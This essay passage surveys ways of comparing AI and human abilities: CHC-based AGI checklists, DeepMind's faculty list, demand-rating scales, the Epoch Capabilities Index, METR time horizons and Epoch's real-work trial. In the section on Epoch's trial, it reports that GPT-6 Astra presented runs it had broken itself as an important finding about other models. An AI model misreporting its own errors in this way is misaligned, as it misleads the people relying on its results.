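José Hernández-Orallo, who has long worked on measuring machine intelligence, belongs to a group that is more optimistic about comparing people and AI. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human and AI errors correlate once researchers have a good measure of difficulty. For example, both people and models fail more often as sums get harder, and models succeed less often on software tasks that would take a person longer. The group therefore thinks it can put people and AI on shared scales of difficulty.

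This result and the weak agreement on items in LEVANTE can both be true, because the correlation depends partly on how widely the items vary in difficulty. Suppose an item's difficulty for an AI equals its difficulty for people plus a random amount with a standard deviation of one logit. The two difficulties correlate at 0.95 if human difficulty has a standard deviation of three logits across the items, but at only 0.29 if it has a standard deviation of 0.3. LEVANTE's items suit children from 5 to 12, so a narrow range of difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. Pictures may matter more, since Romero and colleagues left out items that need visual material, and the models in both LEVANTE and ConceptARC had the most trouble with pictures.

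Even a high correlation would not rule out a missing ability. In LEVANTE, broadly the same tasks were hard for the larger models as for the children, but the models still performed at chance on mental rotation.

### When a different route is a lack

Defenders of AI can accept nearly all of this and still say that reaching the right answer by a different route is not a defect. A calculator doesn't carry the one as a child does, and people don't consider that a flaw. Beger and colleagues agree that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes what we want, as when a system finds patterns in protein sequences that people had missed.

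Reaching the right answer by a different route still counts as an ability if that route keeps working when the situation changes. People who recognise friends by their hair do well until a friend has it cut. The horse Clever Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer. In both cases the usual tests could not tell the two routes apart, and someone had to find a case in which they led to different answers. Sometimes the other route is clearly no ability at all. François Chollet noted in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can work out the solution to a known type of test item and write it into a program, which then passes without being able to solve anything else.

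Claude's rule about the second smallest number would fail if someone numbered the colours differently. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on the main ARC benchmarks suggested that models had become too closely fitted to the standard numbering.

A broader check is to test the same rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three named models solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Each of the five models passed all the new tasks on only 21–58% of the puzzles, 25–52 points below its ordinary score. On 50 new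 handmade puzzles, that share was 1–8%.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a test-taker who passed each of five independent tasks 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also mostly ran with little time to reason. More importantly, no comparable group of people did the five new tasks, so nobody knows how far human scores would fall.

When a model had written a correct program but got one of the other tasks wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed here, because a wrong answer must disagree with a correct program. The figure is therefore less informative than it looks, although the researchers take it as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The models' mistakes after writing a correct program do count against them, but each task ran in a fresh session in which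 the model could not see that program.

Consistency is a simpler test, because a person who has understood a puzzle's rule should be able to apply it again. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The study used models whose weights anyone can download, which are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been unrelated to one another, its average accuracy of 63% would have produced a perfect ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it did much better than applying a half-right rule at random. But testing a single grid per puzzle would have badly overestimated how often it had a rule that worked every time.

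Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations were more similar for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for puzzles about the same concept, such as "inside and outside". The designers had grouped the puzzles by concept, but grouping them by operation doesn't seem to rule out success. A tiny network trained only on these puzzles also grouped them mainly by operation. With three examples of each puzzle to learn from, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. When the researchers trained it again with 24 examples of each, it did so in 58%, more than any of the large models. That network, at least, had been limited by how much it could learn from three examples.

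## Using lists of human abilities and common scales to assess AI

Testers can list the abilities people have and check an AI for each one, instead of relying on a single total score. The best-known list is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three levels as the general factor, g, at the top; 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing, in the middle; and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

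CHC lists ways in which people differ. Psychologists gave people many tests, grouped the tests using factor analysis, and named an ability after each group. Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of results for a 1993 book. An ability that everyone in those samples had to the same degree could not have produced a factor. So if measures of human differences can't show what an AI lacks, we would expect a checklist made from CHC to miss what it lacks too.

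### A checklist for AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made such a checklist in *A Definition of AGI*. Their co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. The checklist covers ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score, and anyone can score a system by testing it on the tasks described.

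| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The memory storage tasks are easy for people. A test-taker might have to name someone they met yesterday, summarize the ending of a story they read the day before, or repeat a shopping list. Neither model scored any points for linking new facts, remembering the gist of something, or remembering it exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia", because users have to explain everything again in each new conversation.

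A list drawn from human differences therefore did show that an ability nearly everyone has was missing. Almost everyone remembers something, but people differ in how well they remember, and that variation was enough for factor analysis to find a memory factor. Psychologists wrote tests for it that a patient like H.M. fails. CHC should miss only abilities that people have to nearly the same degree.

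The people who adapted the tests deserve some of the credit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the origin of CHC, which had nothing to do with debates about AI, from later choices about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. Those choices can affect whether a test reveals a gap. For example, a standard clinical memory test checks recall of a story after about half an hour. A language model could pass it within one conversation because the story would still be in its context window, the text it can read at once. To find the gap in the model's memory, a tester has to ask about the story in a later conversation.

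The gap was also easy to find, because anyone who used a chatbot in 2023 knew that it forgot earlier conversations. The result therefore doesn't show that the checklist would reveal a gap nobody had noticed.

The total is less informative than the separate scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets great strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% with no lasting memory, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. A stricter formula would not solve the problem. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero and hide all of GPT-5's gains.

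Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on their website for only these two models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score of 57% is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What the checklist leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of the 16 broad abilities in CHC, including smell, touch and motor skill, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half the total score to sensory and motor ability. Under that scheme, a system with full marks for reasoning and language but none for sensing and moving would score 0.5 out of 1.

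The omission of world construction matters more for Benson-Tilsen's argument, though the checklist does include some of what world construction produces. Two points go to common sense, tested with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and GPT-4 got both. A child learns this by dropping things and a model can learn it by reading, but the question doesn't show which happened. Another task, spotting physically impossible events in short videos, is closer to what infants do in the laboratory.

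The task on the checklist closest to forming a new concept is a card-sorting game, in which the test taker works out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It is worth one point, which GPT-5 didn't get. Nothing on the checklist tests whether a system could form the concept of a chair from experience, or how much experience it would need. CHC came mostly from tests for people who had formed such concepts years earlier, so the moderate version of the charge fits best here, that suitable tasks could exist but test makers had no reason to include them.

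Planning is also worth only one point, and the example task is to plan a two-week trip between three cities. E.V.R., whose working life collapsed despite his superior test scores, might well have passed that task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the checklist excludes acting autonomously and does not specify whether answering when prompted is enough.

### A list that starts from what people share

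Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It is based on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. Most of this evidence comes from what Cronbach called experimental psychology, which studies what people have in common, so an ability can be on the list even if people hardly differ in it.

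Eight of the list's ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Under learning, the list includes concept formation, language learning and learning by watching others, the skill in which two-year-olds most outperformed chimpanzees. Under memory, it includes intuitive physics and remembering to do something later. The list covers much more of what infants and toddlers do than the CHC checklist does.

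But the proposed scoring has the same problem as tests built to rank people. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of adults it outperforms in a representative sample of those who finished secondary school. If every adult can do a task, a system that succeeds only ties with them, so it outperforms nobody, just like a system that fails. Mixing such tasks with harder ones helps, because failing the easy ones then lowers the combined score. Burnell and colleagues do want to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

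But combining scores can also hide a missing ability. Learning has six parts on this list, so a system that scored 100% on five and zero on concept formation would average 83%. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the results. Anyone using their list to look for missing abilities would need to publish the score for each part and check whether the system could do the task at all.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues think a huge context window only disguises a lack of lasting memory, because it uses a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, however it keeps track of information. On their view, a model that writes notes for itself and reads them the next day could get credit for memory. That seems fair if the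 notes work as well as remembering would, and we should be able to check that with a long enough task. Burnell and colleagues accept that some tools would spoil a test. For example, if a system can look up historical facts on the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory.

This plan has not produced results yet. The published profiles describe three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build such tests.

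### Rating items by what they demand

Both lists still need tasks, and someone has to decide how hard each task is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, judge this by what a task requires instead of how many people pass it. Their method, which *Nature* published in April 2026, has four steps:

1. Write a rubric for each kind of demand, with levels from 0 (none) to 5 and above, and three examples for each level. They wrote 18, of which 11 cover mental abilities, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.
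2. Have a language model apply the rubrics to every item. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86, on average, with levels that five people had agreed on.
3. Give the items to an AI. For each ability, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher, and plot how often the AI succeeds at each level. Its ability is the level at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance.
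4. Compare these abilities with the demands of a new item to predict whether the AI will pass.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science by this method and got 62% of the relevant items right. If testers had added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, its percentage would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3. That figure also wouldn't change if other models did better or worse, whereas an IQ depends on how the norm group scored.

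The Sally-Anne task, a classic test of whether children understand that others can be wrong, shows how the rating works. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test taker must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The rater compares the task with the examples in the rubric for modelling other minds. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4, because the test taker has to follow a false belief. For quantitative reasoning they suggest 0, because the task involves no numbers. If the tester offers only "basket" or "box", a guess succeeds half the time, so the item's unguessability is 50%. The task is also famous, so it should rate low for unusualness, a sign that a model may have memorised the answer. An AI with a mind-modelling ability of 2 would probably fail an open-ended version, and its profile would show that this ability is below the level the task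 requires.

Nearly all healthy children pass this task by about age six, yet it still rates a 4. Its demand rating doesn't fall just because everyone can pass the task, so in principle these scales avoid the problem that made intelligence tests leave out abilities that everyone shares.

Zhou and colleagues took their items from existing AI benchmarks, so their set has the same gaps. Only about 300 items were usable for testing the ability to model other minds, and in natural science none were left at level 0 or 1. The fitted success curve falls steadily as items get harder, so a model that does well at level 3 appears almost certain to succeed at level 1, even if nobody has tested it there.

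None of the 18 rubrics covers lasting memory, so these scales could not have revealed the gap that researchers found with the CHC checklist. Zhou and colleagues encourage researchers to add rubrics, but even a scale that isn't based on differences between people can't measure an ability its designers left out.

The ratings predict results. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to forecast from an item's ratings whether a given model would pass, then tested it on whole benchmarks it had not seen. Given a random success and a random failure, it ranked the success as more likely about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model trained on the text of the items reached 69%. This is good evidence that the demands matter for AI as well as for people, at least for written questions.

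### Anchoring the levels to the world's population

A level 4 in logic and a level 4 in social understanding need not be equally impressive. Romero and colleagues want to make levels comparable by tying them to the share of the world's population who would pass:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, an item that 1 in 10 people would pass is at level 1, and an item that 1 in 100 would pass is at level 2. To estimate p, they take real success rates from sources such as international school tests. They then have a language model adjust the rates for the rest of humanity, allowing for age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. They find that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

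They checked the adjustment by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the full sample, and the best versions had low errors. But no representative sample of the world has taken these tests, so the last step, extrapolating from test-takers to everyone, depends on the model's estimate.

The formula also squeezes together the abilities that nearly everyone has. The Rasch model, which measures difficulty in logits, spreads them out:

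| Share of people who pass | Level with base 10 | Difficulty in logits for a person with an ability of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.05 | −2.2 |
| 99% | 0.004 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.0004 | −6.9 |

Failing an item near level 0 is still easy to interpret, since nearly everyone can do it. But level 0 is the bottom of the scale, which can barely distinguish tasks that one in ten adults can't do from tasks that one in a thousand can't.

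If 90% of the world's people would pass the Sally-Anne task, its level on this scale is 0.05, compared with 4 on the rubric. Romero and colleagues fit a separate base to each ability, but the base would have to be about 1.03 to put this task at level 4, and most people would then pass even an item at level 20. The two scales disagree because the rubric measures how much a task requires, while this scale measures how few people can do it.

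### Whether any scale fits a strange mind

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that researchers can put minds as different as ours and an AI's on one scale of general intelligence. Such a scale needs a list of tasks and a weight for each, and they think nobody has a principled way to choose either. The same system might get very different scores under two equally reasonable schemes.

GPT-5's scores on the CHC checklist show this. It gets 57% when all the abilities are weighted equally. Dropping memory storage raises the score to 63%, while giving it half the total weight lowers the score to 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one choice among many.

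Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to failures. AI image classifiers can make mistakes no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. On this view, an AI can fail at something every child can do and still be intelligent, just as it can get a high IQ score without having the usual human abilities. If so, the lack of a universal human ability doesn't by itself prove that an AI is far from AGI.

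One reply is to give up the single number and keep the separate scales. The *ADELE technical blog*, by the team behind the demand ratings, proposes that all mental tasks draw on a moderate number of basic abilities, which people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that choosing those abilities is just as arbitrary as choosing weights. The best answer is the successful predictions on unseen benchmarks. An arbitrary list would probably have predicted much less, though this success doesn't show that the list is complete.

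Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that intelligence in both people and AI should be defined as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. This avoids treating human puzzles as the standard. But a system may predict the next word very well and the path of a ball badly, so anyone who wants a total score still has to decide how much each prediction counts.

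Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. By generality they mean average success over a wide range of tasks. They don't assume that a hidden trait explains the successes or that the tasks must stay fixed. The average still weights each task by its chance of being drawn. They also recognise that the average can be the same for a system that fails only trivial tasks and one that fails only the hardest, so they propose looking at how success changes with difficulty and measuring how widely the successes spread.

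Their measure of spread doesn't solve this either. Suppose tasks have ten levels of difficulty, with 1 the easiest. One system passes only levels 1 to 8, and another passes only levels 3 to 10. Both pass eight neighbouring levels, so their spread and average are the same. A tester would have to look at the results level by level to see that the second system fails the tasks everyone else finds easy.

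## How rankings of AI models can hide what they all lack

Researchers usually publish benchmark results as a ranking of models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI testing, uses a definition in which researchers choose a benchmark "as a shared framework for comparing AI models". The review also lists finding weaknesses as one use of benchmarks. Ranking models is different from finding their weaknesses, because a weakness that every model has doesn't help rank them.

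### How tasks get onto a benchmark

Test developers tend to retire tasks that every model can do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The test was rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months because the original no longer separated the models, and Astra scored 39% on the new version. The research group Epoch AI similarly removed a simple chart-making task from a test based on its own office work, once Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do the task in one try (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

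A task that every model fails doesn't help rank them. Developers also often run benchmarks while building a model to see whether it is improving, and they can't see that from a score that stays at zero. But benchmark makers like tasks that today's models fail and next year's might pass, whereas IQ test publishers have no reason to expect next year's adults to be much cleverer. So if someone thinks of a task that all models fail, it has a better chance of getting onto a benchmark than a task that all adults fail has of getting onto an IQ test.

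Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case, because its makers chose questions that models failed. The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors tried each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected any that the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and human experts reduced these to a public set of 2,500.

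The first scores were very low, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1, which took only the text questions. The organisers say this was partly by design. The scores were above zero because models don't always give the same answer. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, it will miss that question in a single screening try nine times out of ten. The question is then kept, and the model may answer it correctly in the real test.

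Here, then, is a benchmark made entirely of questions that the leading models had just failed, which sounds ideal for finding what they all lacked. But the organisers also wanted short answers that a computer could check, and they prohibited open-ended questions. Most of the questions need graduate-level training or very specific knowledge, such as how many tendons a certain bone in a hummingbird supports. Nearly everyone would fail them. A question that any child could answer and no model could would have passed the first filter, but it had no place in an exam about expert knowledge. (Humanity's First Exam, a later benchmark, uses questions that people find easy.)

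AI models' weakness on these questions also did not last. GPT-5 scored 25% in 2025, and noze reports 65% for Claude Fable 5.1, with access to tools, in September 2026.

### Five models and one factor

Suppose five models take three tasks, each scored out of 100:

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 2 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | 65 | 2 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | 2 |

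Each model's score on B is five points below its score on A, so the two correlate perfectly. The variance is 200 on both A and B, and zero on C. One factor, with equal weights on A and B and zero weight on C, explains all 400 units of variance. If every model scored 90 on C instead, the weights and the ranking would be the same.

The average of the three tasks does reflect C. Model 5 averages 77.5 on A and B, but 52.3 across all three. Like other totals, though, this average doesn't show which task the model is weak on.

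Noise in real scores can make this problem worse. Suppose the five models scored 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3 on C. Analysts usually rescale every task to the same variance before looking for factors, so these tiny differences would count as much as the 40-point range on A. The analysis would then find a second factor that accounts for a third of the variance but consists purely of noise in C. It still wouldn't show that all five models were bad at C.

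### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which predicts each score from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Rasch model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items, with a slope added. C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is lower when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

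Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they overlap enough to compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

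They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose it because it was the simplest thing to try. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. But several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better, which may mean their developers had different priorities.

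A weakness that all the models share would cause hardly any errors in the formula's predictions. If every model from GPT-4 to GPT-5 scored 2% on a benchmark, the formula, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 6, would predict 1.2% for GPT-4 and 3.4% for GPT-5, which is close enough that nobody would investigate. The models' capability scores would barely change, because the formula would account for the low results by rating the benchmark as extremely difficult, even if every four-year-old could do it.

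The problem would also look like one that progress will fix. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 a year. At that rate, models would go from GPT-5's level to 50% on the imaginary benchmark in about six years. But a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 9.9 fit the 2% scores just as well, and would make it 13 years. The data give no reason to prefer either date, or to assume that the same progress would ever fix the problem. Ho and colleagues make a milder version of this point about real benchmarks when they say that the formula probably overestimates the difficulty where few models do well.

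Epoch has since changed the units. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November, report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 23 October, the leading scores were:

| Model | Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |
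| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |

Epoch also publishes separate indexes for some subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, three points behind Fable 5.1. Separate indexes help show where one model is weaker than another. They wouldn't show that every model lacks a particular ability unless Epoch made an index for that ability and compared the models' scores with people's.

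Even the ranking depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch's newest method gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 65.7 to 61.2. The 99% figure therefore depends on the strong assumption that Epoch's formula and choice of benchmarks are right.

The gaps between scores are even harder to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can put models roughly in order but can't establish how much better one is than another. One extra point might reflect a huge gain in some ability or almost none. If that's right, we can't treat the five points between Astra and Fable 5.2 as a measure of progress towards human-level AI, let alone work out how much progress is left to make.

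### A general factor in AI models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on mental tests. Several studies have looked for a general factor behind this:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounts for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76.
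- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%.
- *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, finds a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the general factor's share at 65.6% of the variance, and also describes an earlier study of 29 models in which tasks correlated at 0.56 on average.
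- *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) finds one main factor in eight tests of Danish, and much the same in collections of Scandinavian and English tests.

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks can matter a lot. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a coding test, correlate at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that isn't one of the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. But some of the correlations in that study could rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 may be due to chance.

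A general factor means that a model's score on a few benchmarks is a decent guide to its score on similar ones, so we would learn little from adding an eleventh benchmark of the same sort. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws this conclusion from its own 75% figure and proposes testing models on more basic mental tasks instead.

But the factor may not be a single ability inside the models. Developers improve many things at once, so newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose scores in coding and history are unrelated among models of the same generation, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, but every generation averages 20 points higher than the last on both. Across three generations, the two scores will correlate at 0.91. Arithmetic and spelling scores would correlate for the same reason if a psychologist tested children aged 6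 to 16 without allowing for age.

Size is another possible cause. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. Their title leaves open whether the factor indicates "general intelligence or achievement", and a correlation with size doesn't settle that question.

Whatever causes the factor, it describes how models differ. It can be strong whether the models share every human ability or all lack the same one, as with task C.

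### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which doesn't depend on comparing models with one another. It is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model itself may finish such a task much faster, or fail after working on it for longer.

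METR first times people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve like this one:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes, β is the slope and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

A task's difficulty can be measured by how long it takes people, rather than by how few people can do it, as IQ does. Copying out a long novel by hand takes weeks, but almost any literate adult could do it. A grandmaster may need only seconds to find a chess move that hardly anyone else would see. The chess move is far harder than the copying by rarity, but far easier by time. A scale based on time can therefore give weight to abilities that everyone has, such as staying on task and noticing when something has gone wrong, if long tasks need them.

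A time horizon can also hide the lack of an ability that people use in very short tasks. Recognising a friend takes a person about a second, and the curve used to estimate the horizon assumes that short tasks are easy. With a slope of 0.6, it would give a model with a five-hour horizon a 99% chance of success on any task that takes a person ten seconds. If no ten-second task in the set needs the missing ability, the results won't show that this prediction is wrong for tasks that do.

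Tasks can also be too short for some abilities to matter. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the group's original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it had to add longer ones as AI capabilities rose. A person can finish a day's work without remembering last week. Similarly, H.M. kept his IQ score because the test never required him to retain new memories.

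Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. According to the title of METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

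The time horizon agrees closely with Epoch's ranking. Ho and colleagues found that models' capability scores explain 85% of the variance in the logarithm of their horizons. Their formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. This is good evidence that both measures track something real about progress, but a gap shared by all the models would barely affect the agreement.

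People often read much more into the horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that posts sharing METR's chart tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Human time alone is a poor guide to that. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, review three benchmarks of paid work, and the order of their top scores in February 2026 doesn't follow the length of the tasks:

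| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research and writing in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video and other media | 29 hours | 4% |

Models did much worse on the two-hour tasks than on the seven-hour ones. The scores aren't directly comparable, because APEX-Agents adjusted its tasks to be hard for models and the three benchmarks use different grading. Still, the gap suggests that a task's length is only part of what makes it hard for an AI.

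### A test on real work at Epoch

In November 2026, Epoch's staff gave six AI models real tasks from their own jobs (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The first round, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart say each model got roughly the information a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

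Graders marked the work against a list of requirements they would also apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the job is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

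The models did best at clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worst where the task called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

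The models may have failed because they lack professional skill, rather than a universal ability such as the common sense to suspect your own mistake. The test compares them with trained professionals, and most adults couldn't do Epoch's work either. Human researchers, too, mistake faulty equipment for discoveries. The models also had no chance to ask a question or correct a first draft after some feedback, as a colleague could have.

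The test does show that a good ranking can leave out something important. Epoch's index had the order roughly right, since Fable 5.1 and Astra were also near the top of it and the models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks. But it contained no information about whether the best model was good enough. Hong and colleagues found that out by setting a standard before they looked at which model came first, as a driving examiner does.

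To find a weakness common to all six models, we would need the results for each requirement. If the models each missed a different 35%, they would have no common weakness. If they all missed the same requirements, someone should investigate what those requirements have in common.

### Whether broad tests would expose a shared gap

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that a missing ability doesn't need its own test to be noticed. Real work draws on many abilities at once, so a serious gap should lower scores on many kinds of tasks.

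Suppose a project requires a range of ordinary skills, on which five models succeed 40% to 80% of the time, and one other ability, on which each model succeeds only 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the models will complete between 2% and 4% of projects. They will rank in the same order as they do on the ordinary skills alone, but anyone would notice scores that low.

The Remote Labor Index may be a real example. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for clients, so nobody designed them around the strengths of AI. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February, 4%, but it scored 30% on APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham attribute the lower score partly to the length of the projects and partly to a weakness with images and other media that models across the field share. A test with only text questions would have missed that weakness, however many models took the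 test.

But a low score can have causes other than a lack of ability. The first models to take the Remote Labor Index had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Programs such as Photoshop didn't run on the system provided. The organisers later allowed more time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, which makes a lack of ability a more likely explanation. Brand and Burnham nevertheless suspect that the set-up was still limiting the models' performance.

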